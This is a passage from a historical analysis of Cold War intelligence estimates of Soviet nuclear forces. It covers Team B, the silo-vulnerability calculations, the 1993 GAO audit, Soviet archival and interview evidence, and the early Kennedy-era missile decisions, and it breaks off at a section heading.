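The outside challenge to the agencies began in 1975, when the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens who advised the White House, proposed that outsiders write a rival assessment of Soviet forces. William Colby, the CIA director, resisted, saying he could not see how an ad hoc group would produce a more thorough one. One of his deputies noted that the board members pressing hardest for the plan already disagreed with the agencies, and warned that the board might seem to want an organisation whose conclusions would be "more compatible with their thinking". Colby's successor, George Bush, approved the plan in May 1976. Anne Cahn, a former official of the American arms control agency who obtained many of the papers after suing the CIA, gives this account in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear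 Triad* (1994), the published record of a hearing.

There were three Team B panels. One studied the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, another studied defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic objectives. Pipes's panel received most of the publicity, and "Team B" usually refers to his group, but the accuracy panel had a more direct effect on the silo calculation. The agencies at first contested its conclusions, then changed their estimate of missile accuracy from 470 to about 400 metres. Soviet records later showed that the new estimate was further from the truth. The change did not greatly alter the calculated threat, but it mattered because the agencies had already begun to think of Soviet missiles as more accurate when the improved missiles appeared a year later.

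Pipes's panel tried to explain what the missiles were for. In the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), the panel says its task was to look at the data independently and determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the agencies believed. This was closer to a lawyer's brief than to an ordinary intelligence question, and no panel was assigned to argue the opposite. The members, all known for hard-line views, included Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and their advisers included Paul Nitze.

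The panel mainly criticized the agencies for relying on technical or "hard" data while neglecting Soviet history, the structure of Soviet society and what Soviet leaders and generals said about war. As a result, the panel argued, the agencies had assumed without evidence that Moscow wanted parity with the United States and might want to limit its military spending. The panel had a point, since a test flight can show how accurate a missile is but not why a government wanted it, and the agencies' beliefs about Soviet aims also went beyond their data.

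The panel's own beliefs had no better support. In an article printed with Cahn's, Prados objects that the panel picked quotations from Marxist-Leninist writings to show that Soviet strategy was offensive. The panel also read some ambiguous evidence in the most threatening way, translating the title of a famous Russian military treatise as "the science of conquest" when it can mean "the science of winning". It predicted that by early 1984 the Soviet Union would have more than twice as many Backfire bombers as the 235 it actually had.

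Pipes's panel reasoned more strangely about submarine detection. It found no evidence of a Soviet system that could locate submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that this lack of evidence could imply that the Soviet Union had "deployed some operational non-acoustic systems". This went further than the analysts of the missile gap years, who had only refused to treat missing evidence as proof of absence.

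Pipes defended the exercise ten years later in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*. He began with an American official who was asked about victory in a nuclear war and replied that anyone in that post who failed to prepare for it should be impeached. Pipes wrote that the remark seemed obvious by then. Yet it contradicted mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that had dominated American policy since the late 1950s and held that neither side could hope to win a nuclear war. Pipes presented Team B as part of this change in American thinking. He was right that opinion had moved his way, since the agencies' next estimate after Team B described the Soviet goal as to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". The agencies' change of mind shows that Team B was persuasive, but not that it was correct about Soviet plans.

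*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* summarises a Senate committee's later findings. The committee considered outside review legitimate and thought the Team B panels had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But it found that the panel on objectives contributed less because it reflected only one segment of opinion, a result of how the advisory board and the CIA director had set up the exercise.

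### What the calculation left out

Some American experts objected at the time that the outcome of any nuclear attack was too uncertain for Moscow to exploit its theoretical advantage. The formula does not account for several reasons for that uncertainty.

The two warheads aimed at a silo could interfere with each other, which engineers call fratricide. The first explosion would produce radiation, heat and a cloud of debris that might destroy the second warhead or knock it off course. If the first explosion always disabled the second warhead, the second would be useful only when the first had not exploded. In the worked example, the share of silos destroyed would then fall from 76 to 61 percent at a CEP of 250 metres, and from 50 to 35 percent at 370 metres. An attacker could try to reduce the problem by carefully timing the arrivals, but would have to do so for about a thousand silos at once,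 without a rehearsal.

Another source of uncertainty was the flight path. The Soviet Union tested its missiles from Kazakhstan to Kamchatka, a distance of about 6,300 kilometres. Soviet and American ICBM bases were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres apart, and the route between them ran in a different direction. A missile that flew further would probably miss by more. A small error in what engineers knew about gravity along the new route could also push every warhead off target in the same direction. Sending a second warhead compensates well for random scatter, which CEP measures, but much less for an error that both warheads share.

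The formula also assumes that the American missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. American satellites and radars would probably detect the launch, and the president could then fire the Minuteman missiles before the attack reached them. Relying on this was dangerous, because a missile launched on a false alarm cannot be called back. But a Soviet planner could not count on the president to wait, and if he launched first, the attack would hit empty silos.

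The largest omission from these calculations was the rest of the American force. In 1980 the agencies themselves estimated that the submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet Union's economic value without help from the ICBMs. Even if a Soviet strike destroyed 90 percent of the silos, about 100 missiles would remain, with an average of about two warheads each. Nitze and others replied that a president would not dare to use the submarines against cities.

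Team B's other findings would have weakened the reply that the submarines and bombers were safe. If the Soviet Union could detect submarines, or soon would, the submarines might not survive. The panel on air defence thought the Soviet Union might already be able to stop "most, if not all, penetrating bombers" of the kind then in service. Hafemeister, a physicist, points out that this would require a far higher success rate than one could reasonably expect. The United States also began to arm its B-52 bombers with cruise missiles, which they could launch from over the ocean without flying through Soviet defences.

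### The General Accounting Office audit

In April 1990 the House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to evaluate the strategic weapons programmes of the Carter, Reagan and Bush administrations. The programmes would cost about $350 billion over their lifetimes. GAO examined around 250 technical reports, conducted more than 200 interviews and consulted a 14-member advisory board. In September 1992 it issued eight classified reports, one of them on the vulnerability of the silos. Eleanor Chelimsky, who headed the responsible division, presented the main findings to the Senate in June 1993. GAO had found no Pentagon study in at least thirty years that compared the land, sea and air forces as comprehensively as its own.

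The claimed window of vulnerability, said Chelimsky (1993), in *The U.S. Nuclear Triad*, "was overstated on three counts":

- It ignored the submarines and the bombers on alert, whose thousands of warheads would probably have made Soviet leaders hesitate.
- It used only the highest estimates of the accuracy, yield and reliability of Soviet missiles, and discounted uncertainties that only a nuclear war could have resolved.
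- It ignored the American warning systems, which would have allowed a reasonably rapid response.

Despite these criticisms, the auditors' own calculation mostly favored the Soviet attacker. In written answers that August, Chelimsky (1993), in *Triad Hearing Follow-up*, explained that they had used a Pentagon-supplied method and intelligence data on the most lethal Soviet ICBMs. They assumed that no warhead disabled another (an effect called fratricide), that every warhead exploded at the most damaging height, and that the United States launched none of its missiles before the attack arrived. Only the estimated reliability of the Soviet missiles reduced the damage. The calculation still showed more American missiles surviving than officials had claimed, and she added that allowing for fratricide and unrealistic testing would have increased the number further.

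It is hard to tell how large the disagreement was, because the number of survivors remained classified and Chelimsky did not say which claim the auditors had compared it with. If the audit found 150 survivors, for example, it would contradict the 1978 forecast of 17 far more severely than the 1981 forecast of about 100. The first and third counts criticize what people concluded from the calculation, and a reader can accept them without seeing any classified data. Only the second concerns the numbers themselves, and Podvig's later work independently supports it.

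The audit depended on Pentagon data, and Chelimsky told the senators that some of it was missing, misleading or, in one case involving the B-1B bomber, false. The Pentagon also refused to release reliability data for the warhead of the MX, the new American ICBM. The auditors found that estimates of the missile's accuracy rested on fewer than 25 launches, some with software or hardware that differed from the operational version. If the United States knew so little about the accuracy of its own newest missile, it could hardly have known the accuracy of Soviet missiles to within a few tens of metres.

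### The Pentagon's reply and the case for worst-case analysis

The Pentagon formally agreed with parts of some findings and rejected others. But Jonathan Tumin, who managed the project for GAO, told the hearing that the Pentagon had accepted that analysts had overestimated the vulnerability of the ICBMs.

William Perry, the deputy secretary of defense, praised the audit as careful and objective and said he agreed with most of its conclusions. He objected mainly to comparing weapons by the cost of each warhead that would reach its target. He argued that the forces were meant to deter an attack, and that the United States kept three kinds so that no enemy could believe an attack on all of them would succeed. This sensible defence of having several kinds of force also supported the auditors' first count, because the combination would have protected the United States even if most of the silos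 had been vulnerable.

Perry also thought it unfair to judge the forecasts of the early 1980s by what happened later, because they followed from a long history of Soviet modernisation and nobody could have foreseen the changes that Mikhail Gorbachev would bring. This argument reasonably defends forecasts of how many weapons the Soviet Union would build, but not the silo estimate of 75 to 80 percent, which described what Soviet missiles could do in 1981, four years before Gorbachev came to power.

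The Pentagon made a similar argument about the auditors' findings on Soviet air defences, pointing out that old projections always differ from newer information. Chelimsky agreed that errors were inevitable but said they should normally fall in both directions. The Pentagon had rarely if ever understated the threat, and had greatly overstated it in the vast majority of cases.

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary from 1981 to 1987, did not deny this. "You should always use a worst-case analysis in this business," he told the *New York Times* after the hearing, in remarks that Hafemeister reprints. Weinberger said that the country could not risk being wrong. It had won the Cold War, he said, and if it had won by too much, "if it was overkill, so be it".

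His argument depends on the premise that underestimating an enemy, which might lose a war, is worse than overestimating one, which wastes money. This is a good reason to pay for protection in case a high estimate is right, even if that seems unlikely, but it is not a reason to believe the estimate.

The difference grows when a calculation combines several high estimates. Suppose the highest estimates of Soviet missiles' accuracy, warhead power and reliability each have a one in ten chance of being true. If the three are independent, the chance that all are true is one in a thousand. An official who sees only the final percentage cannot tell how improbable it is.

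Senator John Glenn, who chaired the hearing, raised the argument that Weinberger would later make. He asked Chelimsky how much of the disagreement came from the military's duty to prepare for the worst. Chelimsky replied that prudence might explain why officials exaggerated the Soviet threat, but not why they also exaggerated how well new American weapons would perform. A cautious planner would assume that a new bomber might perform worse than expected. She thought officials who overstated both the threat and the weapons meant to counter it were trying to persuade people to buy something. Her evidence makes caution a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, but it came mostly from the bombers and cruise missiles, so it does not prove that anyone inflated the silo figures to sell the MX.

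Hafemeister, who had worked on the hearing for Glenn's committee, thought that Weinberger's rule created a problem for Congress. If advisers always present the worst case, legislators cannot tell a grave danger from a remote one, and they have no basis for choosing between a new missile and a new submarine. They would have learned more from a range of estimates. With the values used above, about 110 Minuteman silos would survive if the CEP was 220 metres, and about 450 would survive if it was 390 metres.

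## Soviet records and testimony

After the Cold War, researchers could compare the American estimates with some Soviet documents and interview the officers and engineers who had planned the missile force. This evidence is fairly good on what the missiles could do but weaker on what Soviet leaders wanted them for, because most of the relevant papers stayed closed and researchers had to rely on people's memories.

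### The first ICBMs and Khrushchev's bluff

The R-7 was a good space rocket but a poor weapon. It burned liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews could not keep the missile fuelled. It also needed an enormous open launch pad that was expensive and easy to destroy. The Soviet government built a few pads and waited for the R-16, the new ICBM that exploded at Tyuratam in October 1960. The R-16's propellants did not boil away. Meanwhile, Soviet factories built hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could reach Europe.

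Even the R-16 took hours to prepare at first. From 1990, John Hines, a former American army officer, interviewed retired Soviet officers and officials for a study that the Pentagon commissioned. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull published the interviews in 1995 in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. The most talkative witness, General Andrian Danilevich, served on the General Staff, the Soviet military's central planning body, from the early 1960s until 1990. He said that crews stored the early missiles without fuel and kept the warheads elsewhere. They needed five or six hours to fuel the missiles and another two or three to attach the warheads, he said.

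Danilevich also said that the early missiles typically missed by two or three kilometres, so planners aimed them at the biggest cities, such as New York and Washington. They expected to hit airfields and command centres only because many were close to cities. If he was right, Soviet planners were not trying to cripple the bases of the Strategic Air Command, whereas the American forecast of February 1960 started from the number of missiles needed to do so.

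Khrushchev concealed the missile shortage by boasting. He compared Soviet missile production to making sausages, and in November 1959 he claimed that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. Two months later he cited the country's new weapons to justify cutting its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Bluffing was an inexpensive way to discourage an attack and save money on soldiers. The bluff worked in Washington because nobody there could check his claims. But the British heard the same boasts and made lower estimates, so the boasts probably did more to strengthen an American belief than to create it.

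Danilevich recalled that when Khrushchev talked about sausages, the Soviet Union could launch only 200 to 250 missiles. If he meant ICBMs, his figure is far above what American analysts later counted, even for mid-1963. He may have been thinking of a later year or including shorter-range missiles.

### The link to Cuba

When Roswell Gilpatric announced on 21 October 1961 that the United States was ahead, the Soviet Communist Party was holding a congress in Moscow. Two days later the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told the delegates that the Americans were trying to intimidate them. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested, at about 50 megatons. Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, so it was not planned as a reply to him.

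Khrushchev took the more dangerous step in May 1962, when he decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Danilevich gave the shortage of ICBMs as one reason. He said the Soviet Union wanted to increase the damage it could do quickly, and that 60 medium-range R-12 missiles in Cuba would have covered practically every American city of more than 300,000 or 400,000 people. His total was right, but the plan was for 36 R-12s and 24 longer-range R-14s, and the R-12s alone could not have reached the west coast. Danilevich spent the crisis with Soviet troops in Poland, so he must have learned about Khrushchev's reasons later.

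In an account he dictated in retirement, Khrushchev gave the defence of Cuba as his main reason for placing missiles there. The United States had backed an invasion of the island in April 1961, and he had good reason to expect another. He added that the missiles would have evened the balance of power. He was working from memory, and he had an interest in stressing Cuba's defence because an American promise not to invade was the main concession he could point to after withdrawing the missiles.

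Some historians think the American announcement helped cause the deployment to Cuba. Khrushchev had used uncertainty about his missiles as a substitute for having them. Once Washington said publicly that it knew the truth, he needed real missiles within range of the United States, and putting medium-range missiles in Cuba was the quickest way to get them. This is plausible, and it explains why he sent so many nuclear missiles when troops and aircraft might have been enough to deter an invasion.

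However, the evidence that the ICBM shortage motivated Khrushchev is better than the evidence that Gilpatric's speech did. Soviet leaders already knew how few ICBMs they had, and Danilevich mentioned the small force but not the speech. Seven months also passed between the speech and the decision. The shortage would have given Khrushchev a motive even without the speech, although the speech probably made it more pressing.

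The case that exposure caused the later Soviet buildup is even weaker. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,200 of its newer ICBMs. Humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis surely made it easier for the military to get money. The government approved the most numerous of these missiles, the SS-11, in March 1963, five months after the crisis, but it had approved the much larger SS-9 in April 1962, before it. Months before Gilpatric spoke, Penkovsky had reported that a large force was coming.

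### The Kataev papers

The best Soviet evidence on the window of vulnerability comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The collection, held at the Hoover Institution at Stanford, contains copies of official documents and notes Kataev took at the time. Podvig used it to check the American estimates.

| | American estimate | Kataev papers, or Podvig's calculation from them |
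|---|---|---|
| CEP of the first MIRVed missiles | 470 metres, later 400 | 650 to 700 metres |
| CEP of the improved missiles deployed from 1979 | 220 to 280 metres | 350 to 430 metres |
| ICBM warheads | about 10,000 forecast for 1988 | 6,200 to 6,500 planned for the whole of the 1980s |
| Soviet ICBMs that would survive an American first strike, late 1970s | about 650 | about 300 |

Soviet engineers recorded a missile's maximum error, which is about 2.3 times its CEP, so a maximum error of roughly 800 to 1,000 metres corresponds to a CEP of 350 to 430 metres. Podvig also had a plot of where individual warheads landed in tests of the improved SS-17, which directly gives a CEP of about 400 metres. In 1985 the American agencies revised their own figure for the SS-19 to about 390 metres, which is consistent with these results. These three pieces of evidence make the accuracy finding the most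 secure of Podvig's results.

The Soviet Union eventually built missiles with a CEP of 220 metres, but it decided to develop them only in 1983 and began deploying them in 1988. Podvig calculated that in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the silo-destroying capability that American intelligence had attributed to it ten years earlier.

His own data do not quite support his further claim that the Soviet force was never able to destroy most of the Minuteman missiles. By 1983 the Soviet Union had 278 improved SS-18s with ten warheads each, more than enough to send two at every Minuteman silo. With the CEP of 370 metres that the papers give for this missile, and the same hardness and reliability as before, two warheads would destroy a silo about 59 percent of the time. Around 400 Minuteman missiles would then have survived, compared with the 200 to 250 implied by the American estimate of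 1981. The true share destroyed would probably have been lower, given the longer flight to the United States. Still, the records suggest that the threat to the silos was real, though it was smaller and came later than Americans thought.

The papers also show that many Soviet silos were weak. In 1979, 580 of the 1,398 silos, about 41 percent, could withstand no more than 150 psi of blast pressure, and 520 of those could withstand only 30. Fewer than a quarter reached 1,500 psi, the hardest category. In 1985, the share that could withstand no more than 150 psi was still 41 percent. Three of the officers Hines interviewed confirmed that 1960s silos could withstand only about 28 psi.

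Podvig contrasts these figures with American estimates of 5,000 psi and of 15,000 to 25,000 psi. But he took the American figures from researchers outside the government, who inferred them from codes in a NATO target list. The evidence that American intelligence exaggerated the hardness of the silos is therefore less direct than the evidence on accuracy. Testimony from Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed the Soviet missile forces' research institute, also supports the lower American figure. He said that some ICBM facilities of the 1970s could withstand the equivalent of about 5,700 psi, although he may have meant command posts rather than silos.

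The ceiling of 6,200 to 6,500 warheads seems to have been a real plan, because the Soviet Union kept to it. The warheads on the missiles in Podvig's table for 1985 add up to about 6,450. Soviet planners had settled on the total by the early 1970s, years before the SALT II treaty, so the treaty cannot be the only reason they stopped there.

That was still a high ceiling. The United States had about 2,200 warheads on its ICBMs, although it had more strategic warheads overall. Before SALT II banned adding warheads to existing missiles, Soviet officials considered going far beyond the plan with a version of the SS-18 that had 38 warheads. At that number, 278 missiles would have carried more than 10,500 warheads. Podvig suspects that they dropped the idea because it was impractical. American forecasters were right that the Soviet Union could build 10,000 warheads, but wrong to expect that it would.

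These results all come from one collection, and most of the figures come from a single document in it. The papers are those that reached an adviser on the defence industry, who would have seen production plans and test results but not necessarily the military's war plans. They are therefore more reliable evidence of how accurate a missile was than of when Soviet leaders would have fired it.

### Whether the aim was retaliation

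Podvig concluded that the Soviet programme of the 1970s aimed at a force that could retaliate. He traced this aim to a dispute of the late 1960s and early 1970s that participants called the "small civil war". One side wanted to keep building cheap missiles in lightly protected silos, which would be useful only if the Soviet Union fired first. The other side, which largely won, wanted to build fewer missiles but make them able to survive an attack.

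The programmes that followed fit this account. Engineers designed the new missiles to launch within three minutes of an attack on their silos. From 1977 the Soviet Union conducted nuclear tests to find out whether missiles and their electronics could withstand radiation, and redesigned the guidance systems when the electronics proved weak. It spent years on ICBMs that could move by road or rail, despite repeated failures. It also built warning radars and backup communications so that an order to retaliate could get through. But in 1980 it shelved a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate. Podvig argues that a government planning to destroy American silos would hardly have done that.

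Some of this evidence fits a plan to attack first as well as a plan to retaliate. A country that meant to strike first would also want hardened silos and good communications, because it could expect some American missiles to survive and hit back. Missiles that launch quickly suit either plan. The mobile missiles are better evidence of a plan to retaliate, since mobility helps a missile survive without making it more accurate. The guided warhead is more ambiguous than Podvig suggests, because Soviet engineers resumed the project in 1984 and were testing a new version in 1990, although they never deployed it.

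In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis based on the same interviews with Soviet officers, Hines (1995) found no Soviet plan for an unprovoked attack. But the military prepared to fire its missiles in three situations: before an American attack that seemed imminent, while American missiles were in the air, and after they had landed. Officers preferred the first option, called pre-emption, in the 1960s because their missiles took so long to prepare that they doubted they could retaliate at all. Danilevich said planners still favoured it for a time after a 1972 study because "the first to strike would be the one to win". The political leadership renounced pre-emption around 1980, but Hines concluded that the military never completely gave it up.

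In the early 1980s the defence minister, Dmitrii Ustinov, also asked Dvorkin's institute to model a strike on the American silos with missiles flying on an unusually low path, which would have shortened the warning time. The institute found that the low path would make the warheads too inaccurate and unreliable, and advised against planning for it. Podvig could fairly count this as support, since the military's own experts rejected the idea. But the study covered only the low path, so it is not evidence of what they thought of a strike on an ordinary path.

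Soviet planners may have rated their chances of destroying American silos higher than Podvig calculated. In tests between 1964 and 1966, Soviet engineers set off large conventional charges near silos and concluded that a nuclear explosion at ground level up to a kilometre away would probably disable the missile inside. They counted a missile as destroyed if it could not launch within a few hours, whereas American planners wanted visible, permanent damage. A warhead with a CEP of 400 metres would almost always land within a kilometre of its target. The test silos were much weaker than Minuteman silos, so the result does not apply directly to them, but Hines reports that Soviet analysts considered the American silos very vulnerable to explosions at ground level.

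None of this means that Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war, as Team B believed they did. Danilevich described a 1972 exercise in which officers told Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that an American first strike would kill 80 million people and destroy 85 percent of Soviet industry. When Brezhnev had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads, he turned pale, his hand trembled, and he repeatedly asked the defence minister whether it was really only an exercise. Only Danilevich tells this story, but several other officers told Hines that the leadership understood how catastrophic a war would be.

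Team B was closer to the truth about whether the Soviet Union sought superiority. Danilevich said "of course" it did, as did the United States. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled nuclear war for the General Staff, said Moscow officially accepted parity only after 1985. But they saw superiority mainly as a source of security, because they thought the balance was unstable and one side was always pulling ahead.

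### Who decided the numbers

Hines found that the defence industry, more than the military, determined how many missiles the Soviet Union built. Ministries and design bureaus needed to keep their factories busy, and Brezhnev disliked refusing anyone. At one point the country was developing twelve ICBMs at once. In July 1969 the Defence Council, which brought political and military leaders together, met to choose between the SS-17 and the SS-19 and decided to build both. American analysts later took the variety and number of Soviet missiles as a sign of aggressive purpose, but much of both resulted from the leaders' failure to choose between designs.

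Industry's influence also helps to explain why the silos were soft. In 1966 a deputy defence minister argued that the money for stronger silos could buy 72 more launchers. Iurii Mozzhorin, the head of a leading missile institute, replied that building the launchers out of wood would allow even more. Mozzhorin won the argument, but the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, continued to oppose the expense and cancelled a mobile missile in 1968.

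If Hines is right, American restraint would have done little to slow Soviet production. He thought the United States had more effect on the technology the Soviet Union pursued, such as MIRVs, than on the number of weapons it built. The military officers who blamed industry had a motive to do so, since they had lost many disputes with it. But several industrial managers told Hines the same thing, which makes the finding more credible. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had commissioned the study, was still not convinced.

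The interviews have other weaknesses. Many of the men distrusted Hines, some refused to be recorded, and a few records are summaries he wrote from memory. Some of the dates witnesses gave are badly wrong. According to Hines's notes, Danilevich said that American MIRVs in the early 1970s had spurred the development of missiles such as the SS-11, but the Soviet Union already had 982 SS-11s in 1970, the year the United States introduced MIRVs. Kataev insisted that the American MX dated from the 1960s. Witnesses also disagreed about whether Dead Hand, a system meant to launch missiles automatically if an attack killed the leadership, ever went into service. Kataev and one other witness said that it did, while Danilevich and another said that it did not.

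The interviews and the Kataev papers are not wholly independent either. Kataev was one of Hines's witnesses, helped arrange some of the other interviews, and advised him on how the Soviet system worked. Hines tried to check the testimony against the Central Committee and defence ministry archives, but could not get access to useful records from after 1960.

### Soviet fears of an American first strike

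In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Brendan Green and Austin Long found that Soviet leaders worried the United States was becoming able to destroy their forces and doubted they could retaliate, a fear much like the American one. This contradicts the view that both governments felt secure in mutual deterrence and built more missiles only out of habit. According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, Green argued in his later book that the nuclear stalemate was more fragile than most theorists assumed.

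Hines's interviews support them on this point. Almost all the Soviet witnesses said they had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. By one Soviet estimate, better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. Viktor Surikov, a senior missile engineer, said that the General Staff never really accepted a plan to wait and retaliate, because it did not expect its communications to survive. Podvig's figure of 300 surviving missiles was for 1979, and he notes that the number fell as the United States deployed more accurate missiles with more powerful warheads.

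Some of these fears came from misreading American weapons. Soviet satellite photographs showed American silos close together with relatively thin covers. The General Staff concluded that the United States did not intend the missiles to survive an attack and must therefore plan to use them first. Team B had similarly inferred Soviet aims from the design of Soviet missiles. But the fears had some basis. Burr and Savranskaya point out that American war plans consistently included an option to strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming.

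Fearing American capabilities is different from expecting an imminent attack. Danilevich remembered great tension in 1983 but said the General Staff never had a war scare. He said the KGB, the Soviet security service, had exaggerated the danger because it did not understand military affairs.

Podvig's evidence and Green and Long's are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. A government that doubted it could retaliate would spend heavily on mobile missiles, harder silos and backup communications, as the Soviet Union did. It would also be tempted to fire first in a crisis. American officials who feared a Soviet first strike were wrong about the accuracy of Soviet missiles and probably wrong about a deliberate plan to attack, but they had some reason to worry that Soviet commanders would launch before being hit.

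## American decision records and the causes of the buildups

A scare can cause a weapons programme, hasten an existing one, or give officials a public reason for something they wanted anyway. The dates and sizes of the American programmes help distinguish these possibilities. A programme that began before the scare must have had some other cause, although the scare may still have sped it up. If fear of a particular Soviet force determined how many weapons the United States bought, the number should have risen and fallen with estimates of that force.

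### Eisenhower and the Gaither proposals

The United States was already developing its main long-range missiles when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The Air Force had made Atlas and Titan, its first two ICBMs, urgent projects by 1955, and the Navy began Polaris in 1956. Even the bomber alert that the Gaither panel recommended had started on a small scale on 1 October 1957, three days before Sputnik.

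Eisenhower welcomed the panel's ideas for protecting the bombers. According to a record of one discussion, archived online by the human rights group ICAAD, he asked General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, how long it would take to get 15 bombers off a base if each base held only one squadron. Twining said about 20 minutes in ideal conditions. Eisenhower thought money for early warning and more bases would be well spent if the Air Force expected to rely on bombers for a long time. The Strategic Air Command then had 31 bases. By early 1961 it had about 60, with a third of its bombers on 15-minute alert, according to a budget review by McNamara published by the State Department.

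Eisenhower accepted other proposals in part. In January 1958 he asked Congress for about $1.3 billion in extra money, mostly for missiles, warning radars and bomber bases. He sped up Polaris, and the Pentagon approved Minuteman, a smaller and much cheaper ICBM whose solid fuel let crews fire it almost at once. The panel had wanted 240 IRBMs, and the United States eventually stationed 105 in Britain, Italy and Turkey. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the government started or accelerated after the Soviet successes of 1957.

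Eisenhower refused the nationwide fallout shelters, the most expensive item in the report. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records that Leo Hoegh, the civil defence administrator, argued that there was no practical alternative to them, but that the head of the mobilisation office was not ready to recommend them. The department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 360th NSC Meeting* records that, at this later meeting, the Treasury wanted to defer anything that would commit the country to large public shelters. Eisenhower was willing to discuss incentives for householders, provided the government offered them "without hysteria", in the words of another record in the ICAAD archive.

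Eisenhower ended up planning more missiles than the Gaither Report had recommended, although he is known for resisting the report and did resist its advice on shelters. In January 1961 his outgoing administration set goals of 540 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964 and 19 Polaris submarines, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a guide to the records of Kennedy's national security policy. The Minuteman missiles, together with the Atlas and Titan missiles already planned, made roughly 800 ICBMs. The panel had asked for 600, though it wanted them sooner. Minuteman's low price must explain part of the growth, since the panel had been thinking of larger and more expensive missiles.

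### What Kennedy was told in 1960

In *Of myths and missiles*, Day refutes the claim that Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap because nobody had shown him the intelligence. On 23 July 1960, CIA director Allen Dulles briefed Kennedy for about two hours on several subjects, including Soviet missiles and bombers. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department. Dulles reported the exchange to Eisenhower in a letter.

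The estimates of the time make it unlikely that Kennedy knew there was no gap, although some writers say he did. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, writes that CIA briefers told Kennedy so during the campaign. Dulles's letter gives no missile numbers, but if Dulles used the estimate then in force, he would have told Kennedy to expect 140 to 200 Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961. The United States had 42 by then, according to the force table in McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* of September 1961. Reeves also says that the CIA credited the Soviet Union with about 90 ICBMs during the campaign. The official figures therefore gave Kennedy grounds for saying that the Soviet Union would soon have more ICBMs than the United States.

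Kennedy had much weaker grounds for his claims about the gap's consequences than for his missile numbers. "We are facing a gap on which we are gambling with our survival," he told the Senate in 1960. But McNamara's table also lists 1,720 American bombers and 80 Polaris missiles in mid-1961, and on the day before the inauguration Eisenhower told Kennedy that Polaris was invulnerable. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann similarly faults Kennedy less for his missile numbers, which came from estimates the agencies later lowered, than for implying that a new president could change the underlying strategic reality.

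Preble (2004) argues in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* that Kennedy won largely because he skillfully exploited fear of a missile gap. Kennedy's margin in the popular vote was less than 0.2 of a percentage point, so the issue may well have been decisive, but the same is true of almost any other issue in the campaign.

### McNamara's briefing and the first increases

McNamara's background briefing of February 1961, which produced headlines that the missile gap had vanished, was more guarded than most later accounts suggest. Time reported that he called a count of missiles a poor way to judge military strength and said that what mattered was to have no "destruction gap". His remark about Soviet ICBM numbers applied only to that day, and he did not deny that the Soviet Union might move ahead over the next three years. In Reeves's version, McNamara said there was no gap and that any gap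 favoured America, but Reeves wrote decades later, and Time's report fits the intelligence better.

Reeves says McNamara blundered because he thought "not for attribution" meant reporters could not use what he said. When they asked Kennedy about it on 8 February, he said it was too early to judge whether there was a gap. Reeves calls this a lie. The answer was convenient for Kennedy, who was about to ask for more money, but the agencies had not yet withdrawn their high estimates. As late as June, they put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, above the American 42.

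On 20 February McNamara sent Kennedy the budget review, which proposed adding $2.0 billion to Eisenhower's last defence budget of $41.8 billion. About $1.1 billion would go to strategic forces and air defence, $0.8 billion to forces for limited wars, and the rest to research. The main changes to the missile programmes were to speed up Polaris and to build enough factory capacity to double Minuteman production if that later seemed necessary.

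In this secret paper McNamara wrote that deterrence depended on the ability to strike back, and only "in a most indirect way" on a comparison of missile numbers. He did not argue that the United States had to catch up. He worried that two-thirds of the bombers were unprotected in normal times and that an enemy could eliminate all high-level command by destroying about a dozen sites. His concerns resembled the Gaither panel's, but they still depended on the estimates of Soviet missiles. A Soviet force of 50 to 100 missiles could do terrible damage to 60 bomber bases, but the four to six launchers that actually existed could not.

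Preble's argument that the Kennedy administration kept the myth of a missile gap alive to justify a massive buildup describes the public case fairly well, because Kennedy left the question of the gap open while he asked Congress for money. It doesn't describe the case that McNamara made in private. Preble also points out that two supplementary appropriations in 1961 raised the defence budget by more than 15 percent, but much of that money was a response to the Berlin crisis, which led Kennedy to request $3.2 billion in July, mainly for conventional forces. The strategic and air defence items in McNamara's February proposals came to 2.6 percent of the budget.

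By autumn the administration wanted it known that the United States was not behind. According to Reeves, Kennedy edited Gilpatric's speech of 21 October line by line. Gilpatric delivered it to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, but it was meant for Khrushchev. He said the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles, a total that included short-range ones. After that speech, nobody could explain an American missile order by saying that the government believed it was behind.

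### Why about 1,000 Minuteman missiles

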